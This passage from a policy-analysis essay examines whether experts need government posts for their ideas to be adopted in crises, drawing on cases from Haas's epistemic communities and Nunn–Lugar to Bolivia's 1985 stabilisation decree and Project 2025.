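Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, calls such a group an epistemic community. He defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. They may come from several disciplines, but they share four things:

1. values that give them a reason to act
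2. beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about what each policy would do
3. standards for judging evidence
4. a policy aim to which they apply their professional skills.

The definition excludes most groups of experts. Economists as a whole are a profession rather than an epistemic community because they share methods but not values, though Keynesian economists might qualify. Kingdon's hidden participants need only work on the same subject. A lobby may share an aim without sharing beliefs about causes. Haas expected an epistemic community to withdraw from a debate if new evidence undermined its causal beliefs, whereas a lobby would carry on.

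Haas describes three stages by which these groups gain influence. In the first, uncertainty, leaders face a problem they don't understand, and success may also depend on what other governments do. In the second, interpretation, experts explain how the problem works, which rules out some options and may change a government's view of its own interests. In the third, institutionalisation, members take posts and their view becomes routine. He wrote that a community makes its influence last to the extent that it "consolidates bureaucratic power within national administrations and international secretariats".

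Haas thought this sequence often needs a crisis to start it, because habit otherwise keeps leaders from seeing how little they understand. After a crisis, leaders may not know who their allies are, and the usual procedures may no longer work. This explains how outsiders get in during one crisis and become insiders before the next. Haas also expected a group to keep its position until a later crisis cast doubt on its advice, as happened to Sergio de Castro in Chile in 1982.

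Some research that Haas cites suggests the sequence works badly in the fastest emergencies. When heads of state had to decide quickly about national survival, they tended to rely on simplified pictures of the world and resisted changing them. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that organisations facing uncertainty are likely to develop their own sources of information rather than turn to outsiders. Both tendencies favour people whose views the leader already knows. Haas's account therefore seems to fit a slow-building alarm about pollution better than a decision like Johnson's on 4 August 1964.

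### Marine scientists around the Mediterranean

Governments were creating many posts for specialists when the expert communities Haas describes formed. By his figures, the world had about 850 ministries in 1950 and 2,500 in 1975. Newly independent countries account for much of the increase, but the average number of ministries per country also rose, from 12 to 18. Between 1972 and 1982, 118 countries set up agencies for the environment or natural resources.

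In 1975 sixteen Mediterranean states and the European Community adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan, which the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) coordinated. They signed a treaty the following year. Governments had worried mainly about oil from ships, but marine scientists also wanted to control sewage, farm chemicals and factory waste, much of which reached the sea by river. A 1980 protocol covered these sources. It required much more of governments than a rule about tankers did, because it affected their own towns and industries.

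In an earlier article, *Do regimes matter?* (1989), Haas examined why states complied with the plan. He concluded that it had empowered a group of experts, who then turned their governments towards new objectives. UNEP supported monitoring and training in national laboratories, which gave the scientists data, contacts abroad and a reason for ministries to consult them. Haas found that compliance was stronger and pollution policy was broader where these experts had gained a firm position in the administration.

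Algeria's policy changed considerably. Its government at first saw pollution control as a possible obstacle to industrialisation and did not join the treaty until 1981, but it passed a general environmental law in 1983.

The comparison between countries is some of the better evidence that experts' government posts matter, because all these governments had access to the same plan and much the same science. Selection is a problem here too, since governments that already wanted cleaner water had more reason to hire marine scientists. The order of events also complicates the insider claim. If the plan helped the scientists gain influential posts, those posts can't explain why governments adopted it in 1975, though they may explain why governments carried it out and later strengthened it.

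The scientists also had help, because the programme was broad enough for other groups to gain from supporting it (Adler and Haas 1992, *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*). Compliance didn't necessarily make the sea cleaner. Frantzi, in *International environmental regime effectiveness*, describes the plan's effectiveness as ambiguous and dependent on the viewpoint taken.

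### Arms control before and after 1961

The American specialists who developed nuclear arms control took office before their best-known ideas became policy. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the international practice of arms control largely to this group. Adler points out that nobody had experienced a nuclear war in which both sides had the weapons, so leaders' expectations depended on theories and abstract models. Generals therefore had no practical experience they could use to refute the theorists.

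The group formed in the late 1950s around Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Its members wanted to make war less likely, without necessarily abolishing nuclear weapons. They reasoned that neither superpower would attack if the other could always strike back. Missile defences could upset this balance, because a country with good defences might hope to attack first and stop the other's weakened retaliation. Its rival would build more missiles to get past those defences. By this reasoning, both countries would be safer if they agreed to leave themselves largely undefended.

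President Kennedy brought several people from these circles into government in 1961. Jerome Wiesner of MIT became his science adviser, McGeorge Bundy came from Harvard as national security adviser, and RAND analysts joined Robert McNamara's Pentagon. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency the same year. An election rather than a crisis had brought in the advisers and analysts, so they were already in government when the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962.

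The "hotline", a small measure adopted after the crisis, fits the insider claim fairly well. In October 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be translated. The two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link in June 1963. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who advised the Pentagon, was one of several people who had suggested such a link before the crisis. He was a consultant rather than an official, but he had colleagues in office who shared his way of thinking. But the idea was simple enough for others to think of independently, and the delay would have shown almost anyone the need for it.

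Limits on missile defence took much longer. In June 1967 McNamara urged the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, to accept them, and Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack was not. Three months later McNamara himself announced a limited American defence system. The superpowers did not sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty until May 1972, under President Nixon. By then most of Kennedy's experts had left government, though some had kept arguing for limits from outside. Wiesner helped edit a book opposing the American system in 1969, the year the Senate came within one vote of blocking it.

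The community's years in office probably helped its ideas stay in government after the people who brought them had left. But the treaty also suited two governments that faced enormous costs for defences that might not work. Adler's case therefore gives more support to the view that holding posts helps experts' ideas spread and last than to the view that experts must hold a post when the decision is made.

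### Was the ozone hole a crisis?

The international agreement to protect the ozone layer lets us compare what the same community achieved before and after an alarming discovery. In 1974 the University of California chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In *Epistemic Communities*, a reply to the critic David Toke, Dunlop writes that atmospheric scientists committed themselves to this hypothesis before anyone had confirmed it. They told officials and the public that the damage might be irreversible if the United States waited for proof.

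By the mid-1980s, people who accepted this argument worked at the American environmental and space agencies, in the State Department and at UNEP. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978. But the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation and required no cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out.

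Insiders seem to have had a plan ready, but it is less clear that the ozone hole got it adopted. The Vienna conference had asked UNEP to work towards a protocol, if possible by 1987, before the British scientists published their findings. The hole therefore didn't change the governments' timetable, so it may not count as a crisis. Scientists also hadn't settled its cause when the Montreal talks ended. The hole may have made governments more willing to accept large cuts, but that is harder to establish than the sequence of dates suggests. The phase-out of 1990 is a clearer response, because by then measurements had linked the hole to chlorine from CFCs.

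The experts' posts can't explain the change between Vienna and Montreal, because supporters of controls already worked in most of the relevant offices in 1985. Bundy and his colleagues were likewise in office in both June and August 1964. Industry's position on controls did change in 1986, when American manufacturers, who had fought national rules, accepted the idea of international limits that would also bind their foreign competitors.

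The discovery also complicates any test of whether crises favour insiders' ideas. Haas observed that an epistemic community's own findings can create the shock that sends leaders looking for advice. Unlike a bank run, the ozone hole would have gone unnoticed if scientists hadn't measured it. When the people who report a crisis also have a solution to propose, the crisis and the prepared idea aren't independent.

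### Keynes, White and the limits of agreement

The economists who designed the postwar monetary system had about as much access to government as experts can get. John Maynard Keynes had advised the British Treasury from an office inside it since 1940, and Harry Dexter White was a senior official at the US Treasury. Each drafted a plan for his own government early in the war. In April 1944 their teams published a joint statement by experts on an international monetary fund, and in July forty-four countries approved a version of it at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire.

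Haas presents John Ikenberry's study of this settlement as a limiting case, and as evidence that experts could agree only in areas "removed from the political whirl". Trade was not such an area, because the State Department wanted Britain to give up the lower tariffs it charged on imports from its empire, and British politicians defended them. Governments negotiated a charter for a world trade organisation, but the US Congress never approved it.

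American power affected the monetary agreement too. Keynes had proposed a fund that could lend up to about $26 billion, and the United States might have had to finance much of it. White proposed $5 billion, and the final figure was $8.8 billion. This fits Haas's conclusion that networks of experts influence the form of a policy, while the balance of power between states limits how far governments follow the experts.

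*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) gives the experts more credit, summarising the same study as a case in which British and American Keynesians persuaded their governments. The two readings are compatible, because persuading a treasury to accept a fund is an achievement even if the same economists could not have persuaded Congress to accept a trade organisation. Haas classed both these economists and the banking regulators in another of the 1992 studies as only "epistemic-like", so two of the groups with the best official positions were the ones that fitted his definition least well.

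### What have researchers measured?

Dunlop's later handbook chapter, also titled *Epistemic Communities* (2011), found 638 works in 54 disciplines that cited Haas's 1992 article. Few of these works checked whether the experts they described met the four-part definition. Most used the term as a metaphor for any group of experts who advise a government. This literature therefore shows that scholars find the idea useful, but it provides few tests of whether these communities change policy.

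Haas proposed that researchers identify an expert community's members and their beliefs, trace what they did, work out which other outcomes were possible, and compare countries where the community was active with those where it wasn't. But he also suggested looking for members on delegation lists and among the people who brief diplomats. Anyone found that way already has access to government. A study that starts there will miss experts with the same beliefs whom no ministry invited, so it can't show how much the invitation mattered.

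Shared expertise may also influence experts' advice less than the definition implies. Dunlop reports that Mitchell and colleagues surveyed nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union. Despite their common training, the scientists' policy preferences varied with their country and with whether they leaned left or right.

Cross suggests that researchers should ask how cohesive an epistemic community is instead of whether one exists, because more cohesive communities should have more influence. The arms control community is a difficult case for this hypothesis. Adler describes it as several factions that shared some common ground against their intellectual and policy rivals, yet it was among the most influential in the 1992 studies. Moderate agreement may be enough if the opposition is also divided. To avoid the problem with Williamson's coherent teams, researchers must measure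 cohesion before they know the result.

### Do states pick the experts who suit them?

Haas set out this objection himself. Some researchers expect leaders in a crisis to defer to whoever can give credible technical advice, while others expect them to defer only when the advice serves goals they already had. Haas accepted that leaders sometimes want experts merely to justify a decision and take the blame if it goes wrong.

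He gave two replies. After a shock, leaders may not know which policy serves their political interests, so they can't simply choose the expert who recommends it. And experts whom a government recruits for political reasons may stay on and pursue aims it didn't intend. If the second reply is right, holding a post matters even if selection explains the appointment. Researchers can test this by looking for decisions in which the experts got something the leader had not wanted when appointing them. The change Haas reported among Mediterranean governments comes closest to such a case.

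Dunlop's own research on growth hormones for cattle, which she describes in her handbook chapter, also supports the objection. American and European experts interpreted the same evidence differently, and each government used its own experts to defend its existing policy. The political scientist Karen Litfin, who studied the ozone negotiations, complained that Haas's approach neglects how scientific information can simply reinforce an existing political conflict.

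James Sebenius, who contributed a critique to the 1992 collection, thought that Haas's experts were too detached from politics to win. In his view, experts have to bargain with other groups to turn their natural allies into a coalition that can get a policy adopted. Whale scientists, for example, had long been official advisers to the body that regulated whaling, but they lost influence in the 1970s as politicians started listening to environmentalists instead. Dunlop suggests that some of the scientists may have joined the environmentalists deliberately.

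### Posts in several governments at once

A minister with one well-placed adviser may be able to float a currency, but an international agreement needs consent from several governments. The table below gives the chance that all of them agree if each decides independently. In the first column, each government is 80 per cent likely to agree. In the second, an expert in each ministry has raised this to 95 per cent.

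| Governments that must agree | 80% likely each | 95% likely each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 64% | 90% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 16 | 3% | 44% |

Experts raise the chance that a single government agrees by 15 percentage points. Placing them in all sixteen ministries makes agreement among the sixteen governments about sixteen times as likely, though it still fails more often than not. An expert in only one of the ministries would raise the chance from 2.8 to 3.3 per cent.

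Real governments don't decide independently, which helps explain why treaties with many members exist. Haas expected ideas to take hold in a few states or an international organisation and then spread as their officials persuaded others. The American arms control specialists, for example, had no posts in Moscow, but they met Soviet scientists at conferences, and Adler's study describes a Soviet community too. Negotiators can also reduce the number of governments that must agree. The Montreal Protocol could take effect once eleven parties had ratified it, provided they accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. Supporters in Washington and the main European capitals therefore mattered far more than supporters in most other places.

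Experts can also work in international secretariats, which have no equivalent in a purely national crisis. UNEP staff prepared texts and convened meetings for both the Mediterranean and the ozone negotiations, so they had some control over the drafts that every government negotiated. But they couldn't sign the agreements themselves, and any government could refuse to sign.

The committee that planned Europe's single currency included the central bank governors of all twelve member states, so it came close to having an expert in every capital. Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, chaired it. Cross reports that Amy Verdun found the committee was an epistemic community and mattered to the creation of the monetary union. The governors could write a plan in 1989 knowing what each central bank would accept, and most of the plan's main elements reappeared in the Maastricht Treaty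 of 1992. But heads of government had already set the goal of a union when they appointed the committee and asked it to propose stages towards one.

Contacts between experts don't protect an agreement when relations between their governments worsen. In the 1990s American and Russian scientists helped start several programmes to secure nuclear materials and limit the spread of weapons. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of their network, notes that many of these programmes eventually faltered, and that observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

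## Can outsiders succeed through allies, think tanks and trained personnel?

The best-known programme for securing Soviet nuclear weapons began with a bill that the US Senate passed on 25 November 1991, six days after a Harvard physicist with no government post briefed two senators on the danger. The White House had shown little interest in the idea. In August 1985 Bolivia's government ended hyperinflation with a decree that several people outside government also claim to have designed. These two cases help to show whether a plan's author has to be in government or only needs someone in office to take up the plan. Some think tanks, such as the Heritage Foundation in Washington, prepare both policy proposals and candidates for government jobs.

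### Six days in November 1991

In August 1991 communist hardliners held the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, captive for three days. Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, met Gorbachev in Moscow soon afterwards and asked who had controlled the nuclear weapons during those days. Nunn later recalled in a speech that Gorbachev seemed very uncomfortable with the subject. Nunn decided that the United States had to help the Soviet Union look after its weapons. Les Aspin, who chaired the equivalent House committee, wanted to send emergency food. They combined the two ideas in a $1 billion proposal, but withdrew it on 13 November because so many members of Congress objected to aid for the Soviet Union.

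*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) collects the participants' accounts of what happened next. The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, had paid for a Harvard study of the Soviet arsenal. On 19 November its president, David Hamburg, brought the study's director, Ashton Carter, to brief Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee. Carter then stayed to draft a bill with three Senate aides. Two days later he repeated the briefing to sixteen senators over breakfast. The Senate approved the bill by 86 votes to 8, and President George H. W. Bush signed the final version on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

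The participants disagree about some details. Nunn remembered six or eight weeks between the failure of the first proposal and the vote on the second, but the gap was twelve days. The Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’*, a report from the week of the breakfast, confirms that the first proposal had died only the week before. Carter and William Perry, a Stanford professor who attended the first briefing, later dated the Senate vote to 28 November, which was Thanksgiving Day. These errors don't change the order of events, but they are a reason to be cautious about the same people's memories of things that are harder to check, such as whose idea it was.

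### Whose idea was Nunn–Lugar?

The Harvard study took six months, so it probably began before the August coup. It warned that there was "no option to wait, deliberate or negotiate at length". According to the Los Angeles Times, it estimated that the Soviets could dismantle 2,000 weapons a year without American help, and Carter thought the seven years this would take was far too long. He and his colleagues recommended that the American government create an assistance programme.

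Nunn had reached much the same conclusion by September. The proposal that he and Aspin withdrew already included technical help with transporting, storing and dismantling nuclear and chemical weapons. Carter and Perry recalled that the senators and their aides "were working on a similar scheme". A former member of Carter's team said that Carter had not gone to the meeting to promote any particular programme, and that Nunn was looking for policy tools and found several in the study. The same person said that Congress might have lacked the content for a bill without the study, and that the Harvard group could never have turned its ideas into law without the senators. Soskis leaves open how much of the law's detail came from the study.

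The study's clearest contribution was to win over other senators, though its effect is hard to isolate. The bill that passed easily after senators heard Carter was similar to the failed proposal, but it dropped the transport of food, which had made the first look like foreign aid, and it had a respected Republican sponsor. These differences weaken accounts that treat the failed proposal as a control for the briefing's effect. The first proposal also never came to a vote, so we can't count how many senators changed their minds. Lugar later gave much of the credit to warnings from Soviet officials and analysts, who had visited Washington between late October and mid-November to ask for help. But most of those visits came before the first proposal failed, so they can't easily explain why the second succeeded.

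Soskis thinks Nunn might eventually have got a similar law through Congress, but almost certainly not as fast. Speed mattered because the Soviet Union, which owned the weapons, was about to split into fifteen countries.

Bush's officials did little to help. A White House spokesman said during the week of the breakfast that the administration needed no further authority or aid for the Soviets that year. Nunn gave three reasons for the programme's slow start. Administrations of either party give low priority to ideas that start elsewhere. Congress had provided no new money, so the Pentagon had to cut something else to pay for the work. And the new states that inherited the weapons were too disorganised to make hard decisions quickly.

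The outsiders entered government after Congress had adopted their idea. Under President Clinton, Perry became deputy secretary of defense and then secretary, according to NTI (2012), a nuclear security non-profit. Carter ran the programme as an assistant secretary. The Pentagon's report on the programme's 25th anniversary, *Carter*, also mentions Laura Holgate, Carter's assistant at Harvard, and Jane Wales, who had overseen the Carnegie grants. Holgate later managed the programme at the Pentagon, and Wales helped to coordinate it from the White House. These appointments came too late to have caused the 1991 vote, but they put people who believed in the programme in charge of it, after the previous administration had shown little enthusiasm for the idea.

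### Who wrote Bolivia's Decree 21060?

Bolivian prices rose about 200-fold in the year to August 1985, according to *The Bolivian Hyperinflation and Stabilization* by Jeffrey Sachs, a Harvard economist who had a part in these events and later advised Poland and Russia. President Hernán Siles Zuazo made a last attempt to stabilise the economy in February 1985, but abandoned it after 10,000 miners occupied the capital for a month. He called an election a year early. General Hugo Banzer, a former dictator, won 29 per cent of the vote, but Congress chose his rival, Víctor Paz Estenssoro, as president. Paz had led the revolution of 1952 that nationalised the largest mines. On 29 August, three weeks after taking office, he signed Decree 21060. It cut the deficit, freed most prices and let the currency fall, and inflation stopped within ten days.

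At least three groups have a claim to the decree. Ballivián (2025) credits the national business confederation, which hired her as its first economist in 1983. By her account, about eighty businesspeople met over several months to agree on a recovery programme. The chamber of industries opposed a single low import tariff and the chamber of commerce opposed freeing interest rates, but both lost. A newspaper published the full programme on 12 April 1984, the month Bolivia's inflation reached the usual threshold for hyperinflation. The confederation then sent a delegation to Harvard to ask Sachs whether the proposals were consistent with one another. Sachs spent two weeks in La Paz with two of his students, attended meetings that Ballivián arranged, and approved the proposals.

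Toro (2024) instead concludes that the decree "was born at Harvard". He relies on Sachs's memoir, which names David Blanco and Ronald MacLean as the two Bolivians who got Sachs involved while attending a seminar there. Both men were associated with Banzer's party. In the usual account, Sachs helped the party draft a stabilisation plan shortly before the election. Banzer lost, but Paz's advisers supposedly saw the plan.

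The third claim comes from inside the new government. Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada, a mine owner and politician in Paz's party, was a central figure in the stabilisation, according to PBS's 2001 interview with him, *Gonzalo Sanchez de Lozada*. According to the writer Naomi Klein's summary of the interview, he described drafting the plan in his living room. She also lists an article, based on interviews with Paz's economic advisers, about how secretively they worked.

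Ballivián dates Sachs's first visit to 1984, whereas Sachs told PBS that he first met the visiting Bolivians in early 1985. She is also claiming credit for her former employer. Her best evidence is the newspaper supplement, because it is dated and anyone can compare it with the decree. She finds the two very similar, but she also calls the remedy "classical and well-known", which weakens the argument from similarity. Any orthodox economist in 1985 would have told Bolivia to cut the deficit and stop fixing prices. Copying would be easier to establish if the two texts shared an unusual detail that the businesspeople had discussed, such as a tariff set just low enough to make smuggling unprofitable.

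Country Studies' *Democracy and Economic Stabilization*, a reference work, supports a mixed account. It describes a team of economists working on the measures throughout August 1985 and the private sector playing a crucial part in shaping them. Most likely, the general programme had been circulating outside government for more than a year, in at least two versions, before a small group close to the new president wrote the decree in about three weeks. Banzer's party also agreed to support the government in Congress, but it signed that pact in October, after the decree, so the pact better explains how the policy survived than where the text came from.

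### Does the ally have to be in office first?

Neither case fits the strong form of the insider claim, which requires an author or ally to have held a government post before the crisis. In Bolivia, the obvious candidates for allies are Paz and Sánchez de Lozada, who came to power more than a year after the hyperinflation began. Unless a historian finds a supporter of the programme among Siles's officials, Bolivia counts against the claim. The businesspeople had nobody in the government that faced the crisis, and they had whatever success they did because voters and Congress replaced that government.

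If insiders are people who hold posts in a ministry, agency or leader's office, Nunn and Lugar didn't qualify, despite their years in the Senate. By that definition, the Harvard group had no ally inside government, and the executive branch accepted a programme it hadn't asked for. The definition is arguably too narrow for the United States, where Congress can write a law and fund it. If senators count, Nunn–Lugar is a good example of an outsider succeeding through a well-placed ally.

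Both cases are strong evidence against the claim that an idea's author must be inside government, but much weaker evidence against the claim that the author needs an ally there. Nunn had already tried to pass a version of the bill. He recruited Lugar, and together they chose the senators who came to breakfast. Most of the 86 senators who voted yes had done no such work, and some had been hostile to aid two weeks earlier. Carter therefore needed one or two committed supporters at the start, who could then get him a hearing with everyone else.

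Carter already knew these supporters. Carnegie and two other foundations had spent years paying for dinners, seminars and exchanges where scholars met legislators, and Carter and Perry had often seen Nunn and Lugar at these events. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the senators had had time to judge Carter's bias before they needed his advice. This work was slow and expensive. MacArthur, one of the foundations, gave the Brookings Institution seven grants between 1984 and 1989, the last worth $5 million over five years.

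The two cases provide little evidence about the weak form of the claim. Other professors must have written reports on the Soviet collapse that no senator read, and nobody has counted them.

### Mandate for Leadership

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, tried to prepare both a set of policies and the people to carry them out. Its *Mandate for Leadership*, released just after Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election, made more than 2,000 recommendations in twenty volumes totalling 3,000 pages. Education Week (1981) reported that it cost $100,000 and had 250 contributors. Heritage also sent Reagan the CVs of possible appointees, including several of the book's authors. Fourteen of its staff served on the transition teams, and one of its vice presidents worked temporarily in the White House personnel office.

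The education chapter's main author was an aide to Senator Orrin Hatch, and seven other authors worked for Republican members of Congress (White 1981). Edwin Feulner, Heritage's president, said that the book came from people "who knew how bills are put together". These authors were not insiders as defined here, but they had legislative skills that most outsiders lack.

How much of the book Reagan adopted is uncertain, because the usual figures come from Heritage and disagree. The Heritage Foundation's *Share the Mandate for Leadership with those who need it most* claims that he had implemented nearly half of its ideas by the end of his first year. Kris Yotam's wiki's *Mandate for Leadership*, a copy of an encyclopaedia article, gives a figure of about 60 per cent "implemented or initiated", which it attributes to the book's authors. Including ideas that were only "initiated" may explain the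 higher figure, since starting a review is much easier than passing a law. At the time, however, Heritage complained in a draft of its first-year assessment that the administration "should and could have accomplished more", according to *Reagan Given Passing Grade By Conservative Think tank* (White, 1981).

Reagan sought to abolish the Department of Education, one of the book's most prominent recommendations, but failed. Hertling (1984) reported that Heritage had accepted by 1984 that this would not happen, and that its next volume suggested how to make the department a "minimum nuisance". Hertling also reported that a number of the 250 contributors had received posts. Support from the president and sympathetic people in the administration was not enough when Congress also had to agree.

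The Heritage Foundation said Donald Trump had embraced 64 per cent of its latest recommendations in his first year, 2017. It also said about seventy of its former employees had by then worked for his transition team or administration.

### Project 2025

In April 2023 Heritage and dozens of other conservative organisations released a new *Mandate for Leadership* of about 920 pages, as part of what they called Project 2025. The project also had a database of people who wanted government jobs, an online training course for them, and a plan for the first 180 days of a new administration. It was a much larger version of the personnel pipeline that the Fundación Mediterránea had provided for Domingo Cavallo in Argentina.

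Trump disowned Project 2025 during the 2024 campaign, and the head of his search for appointees said he would have nothing to do with it. Some of its contributors still took senior posts. Russell Vought, whom Common Dreams calls its chief architect, became head of the White House budget office. Peter Navarro, who wrote a chapter on trade, returned as a trade adviser. Brendan Carr, who wrote the chapter on the Federal Communications Commission, became its chairman. But Vought and Navarro had held similar jobs in Trump's first term, and Carr was already a member of the commission when he wrote his chapter. Trump had reasons to trust all three apart from the project's personnel database, so their appointments are poor evidence that the database worked.

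Outside groups have counted the book's proposals more carefully than anyone did in 1981. The most detailed count is *One Year of Project 2025*, by the Center for Progressive Reform and Governing for Impact, which both oppose the project. It covers 532 domestic proposals, across twenty agencies, that the executive branch could carry out. The Center's *Tracking Project 2025 Update* (2025) gives earlier counts. The Independent's *Trump is nearly halfway through Project 2025 agenda* (2025) reports on a separate list kept by two volunteers. Bloomberg Government's *Over Half of Project 2025 Now in Place, Heritage Foundation Says* (2026) reports Heritage's own claim.

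| Who counted | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Progressive Reform and Governing for Impact | April 2025 | 28% |
| The same | October 2025 | 251 of 532 (47%) begun or completed |
| The same | January 2026 | 283 of 532 (53%) begun or completed |
| Volunteers | August 2025 | 115 of 317 (36%) achieved |
| Heritage | June 2026 | 53% implemented |

The Independent gave the volunteers' total as 46 per cent, but 115 is 36 per cent of 317. Heritage's 53 per cent matches the critics' figure, but Heritage may have borrowed the number instead of making its own count, so the match may not be independent confirmation. Heritage also described as implemented what the critics had described as begun or completed. Both sides have a reason to prefer a high figure, since Heritage reported its success in a fundraising email and its opponents want to show how dangerous the project is.

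The pace slowed during the year, with only 32 more proposals begun or completed between October and January. A government shutdown explains part of the slowdown, and officials had probably done the easiest things first. The count leaves out proposals that need a new law, the kind with which Heritage had its best-known failure in the 1980s.

A high score doesn't mean that the book caused the policies. Axios' *Trump enacted dozens of Project 2025 goals. Here's what's left* (2026) notes that many of the goals were long-held conservative wishes, and that Trump had promised some himself, such as closing the Department of Education. The political newsletter Tangle found after a year that the administration had also abandoned or undermined some of the book's goals. In other areas the administration went well beyond them, according to Legal Planet's *Project 2025 Was Awful. Trump Has Been Worse*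 (2026). A president who takes what he likes and ignores the rest would produce the same pattern without the book, though perhaps more slowly.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing the book's chapters, each of which covers a department or agency, according to whether the author took a post there. If officials carried out a larger share of the proposals in chapters whose authors had joined them, that would support the weak form of the claim. But Trump might have appointed those authors because he cared most about their subjects, so the comparison would have to account for his campaign promises.

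The 1981 and 2025 cases are only indirect evidence about crises, because an election opened the policy window in both. Heritage knew the date of each election years ahead and could time its books and training to match. Nobody knows the date of the next bank run, so a think tank preparing for one has to keep its proposals current and its candidates available indefinitely. Most crises also create few government vacancies for those candidates to fill, whereas an election creates thousands.

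### Four ways to place an expert

Someone who wants expertise available in a crisis can choose among several arrangements. The comparison below is based mainly on American practice.

| | Speed of entry | Length of stay | Access | Independence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Months | Often decades | Routine, through the office's own papers | Limited in public, but hard to dismiss | Government |
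| Temporary appointees | Days to months, longer if legislators must confirm them | Usually until the leader leaves, or sooner | Best, while the leader trusts them | Low, since the leader can dismiss them | Government |
| Fellows on loan | Months, often on a fixed yearly timetable | One or two years | Depends on the host office | Moderate, since they have a job to return to | A university or foundation, sometimes with the host |
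| Outside advisers | Hours, if someone invites them | As long as the invitation lasts | Occasional | Highest, since they can publish | Their employer or a foundation |

Length of stay matters because only people in post when a crisis begins can have an insider's advantage. Suppose crises in a given field begin at random, on average once every ten years. The chance that at least one begins during a stay of t years is then 1 − e^(−t/10), which is about 10 per cent for a one-year fellow, 33 per cent for a four-year appointee and 86 per cent for an official who stays twenty years. Ten one-year fellows in a row would raise the chance to 63 per cent, but each would have to earn colleagues' trust from the beginning. Fellowships, including those for AI policy, are therefore an unreliable way to have a particular person in government when a crisis begins. They may be better at producing people who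 later take longer jobs there.

Outside advisers avoid the problem of getting into office in time if they have an ally who stays in government. Nunn had been a senator for nineteen years when Carter briefed him. Carter could not have been hired into government between 13 and 25 November, but he didn't need to be, because the senators could invite him. He helped with the first draft, but afterwards he had no say when the Bush administration was slow to spend the money.

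Temporary appointees, by contrast, can start carrying out a plan at once, as Vought did, but they depend on one leader and usually leave together. Heritage accepted that risk in 1980, and Feulner pointed out the next year that the foundation would have had to write off the $100,000 if Reagan had lost. Permanent officials such as those in New Zealand's Treasury don't face this risk, since they can offer the next minister what the last one refused. But they are the hardest group for an outside organisation to supply, because the government chooses its recruits and their work.

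Many of the most effective people in these cases had used more than one route. Carter had worked on controlling nuclear weapons in his first Pentagon job, about a decade before the Soviet Union broke up. He was outside government in 1991, but he knew from experience how nuclear control systems work and what the Pentagon could be asked to do. A professor with the same report but without that experience might have found it harder to draft a bill with Senate aides on the day they met.

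## What does government work do to experts and their proposals?

Ashton Carter's earlier job at the Pentagon made him more useful to the senators he briefed in 1991, but government work can also take away experts' influence or discourage them from using it. James C. Thomson Jr.'s *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) describes how this happened to officials who doubted the Vietnam War. Experts who keep their influence may still leave before a crisis begins, and the government may lose their proposals when they go.

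### Staying silent to stay effective

Thomson, a specialist on East Asia, worked for three senior State Department officials in turn from 1961 to 1964, according to the Overseas Press Club. The third was William Bundy, who supplied drafts of the Tonkin resolution. Thomson then spent two years on the National Security Council staff before leaving for Harvard. In his essay he asked why the government's doubters had made so little difference.

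Part of his answer was what he called the "effectiveness" trap. Officials depend on a reputation for effectiveness, which they can lose by opposing their superiors too often. So they give way on one issue to keep their influence for the next, when the same reasoning applies again. Thomson thought this silenced famous and wealthy officials as well as junior ones. It also discouraged them from resigning, because they would lose whatever small chance they had of preventing mistakes.

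Officials who objected could keep their jobs, but their colleagues learned to discount them. Thomson's White House superior called him a "favorite dove". Johnson reportedly greeted Bill Moyers, an aide who doubted the bombing, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The dissenters felt they had done their duty, while their colleagues believed they had listened to both sides. Superiors also assigned doubters to calm critics of the war. One of Thomson's senior colleagues had dealt with Indochina since 1954 but spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations.

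In Thomson's account, as an issue became more sensitive, cabinet secretaries and presidential assistants took it over and excluded the people who knew most about it. In a crisis, they considered some briefing papers too sensitive even for specialists to check. In Aghion and Tirole's model, busy superiors rely more on their subordinates, but this helps only subordinates who are still involved in the decision. An expert several levels below the minister may therefore have less influence in an emergency than in normal times, even if the government hired them for emergencies.

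In the 1950s the State Department lost its best China specialists to Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against alleged communists. Thomson wrote that the memory of this made the remaining officers less candid about Vietnam a decade later.

His essay is one participant's explanation of a policy he opposed, and he himself stayed in government until 1966. Officials who kept quiet left few records of their doubts, so nobody can count them or know whether speaking up would have changed anything. George Ball's objections are better documented because he put them in writing.

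### What became of Ball's memorandum?

Ball held the second-highest post in the State Department. He had not objected to the air strike of August 1964, but on 5 October he sent a long memorandum to Dean Rusk, Robert McNamara and McGeorge Bundy. According to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the memorandum set out four options: continue as before, take over the war, bomb the North, or work for a political settlement. Ball favoured the last.

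William Bundy recalled that Johnson had asked Ball for the paper at a meeting on 3 October, but neither the president's diary nor Rusk's appointment book shows a meeting that day. If Johnson did ask for it, it is odd that Ball sent it to three other people. By Ball's account, Johnson read it only in early 1965, after Moyers had passed it on. Johnson approved sustained bombing around the same time.

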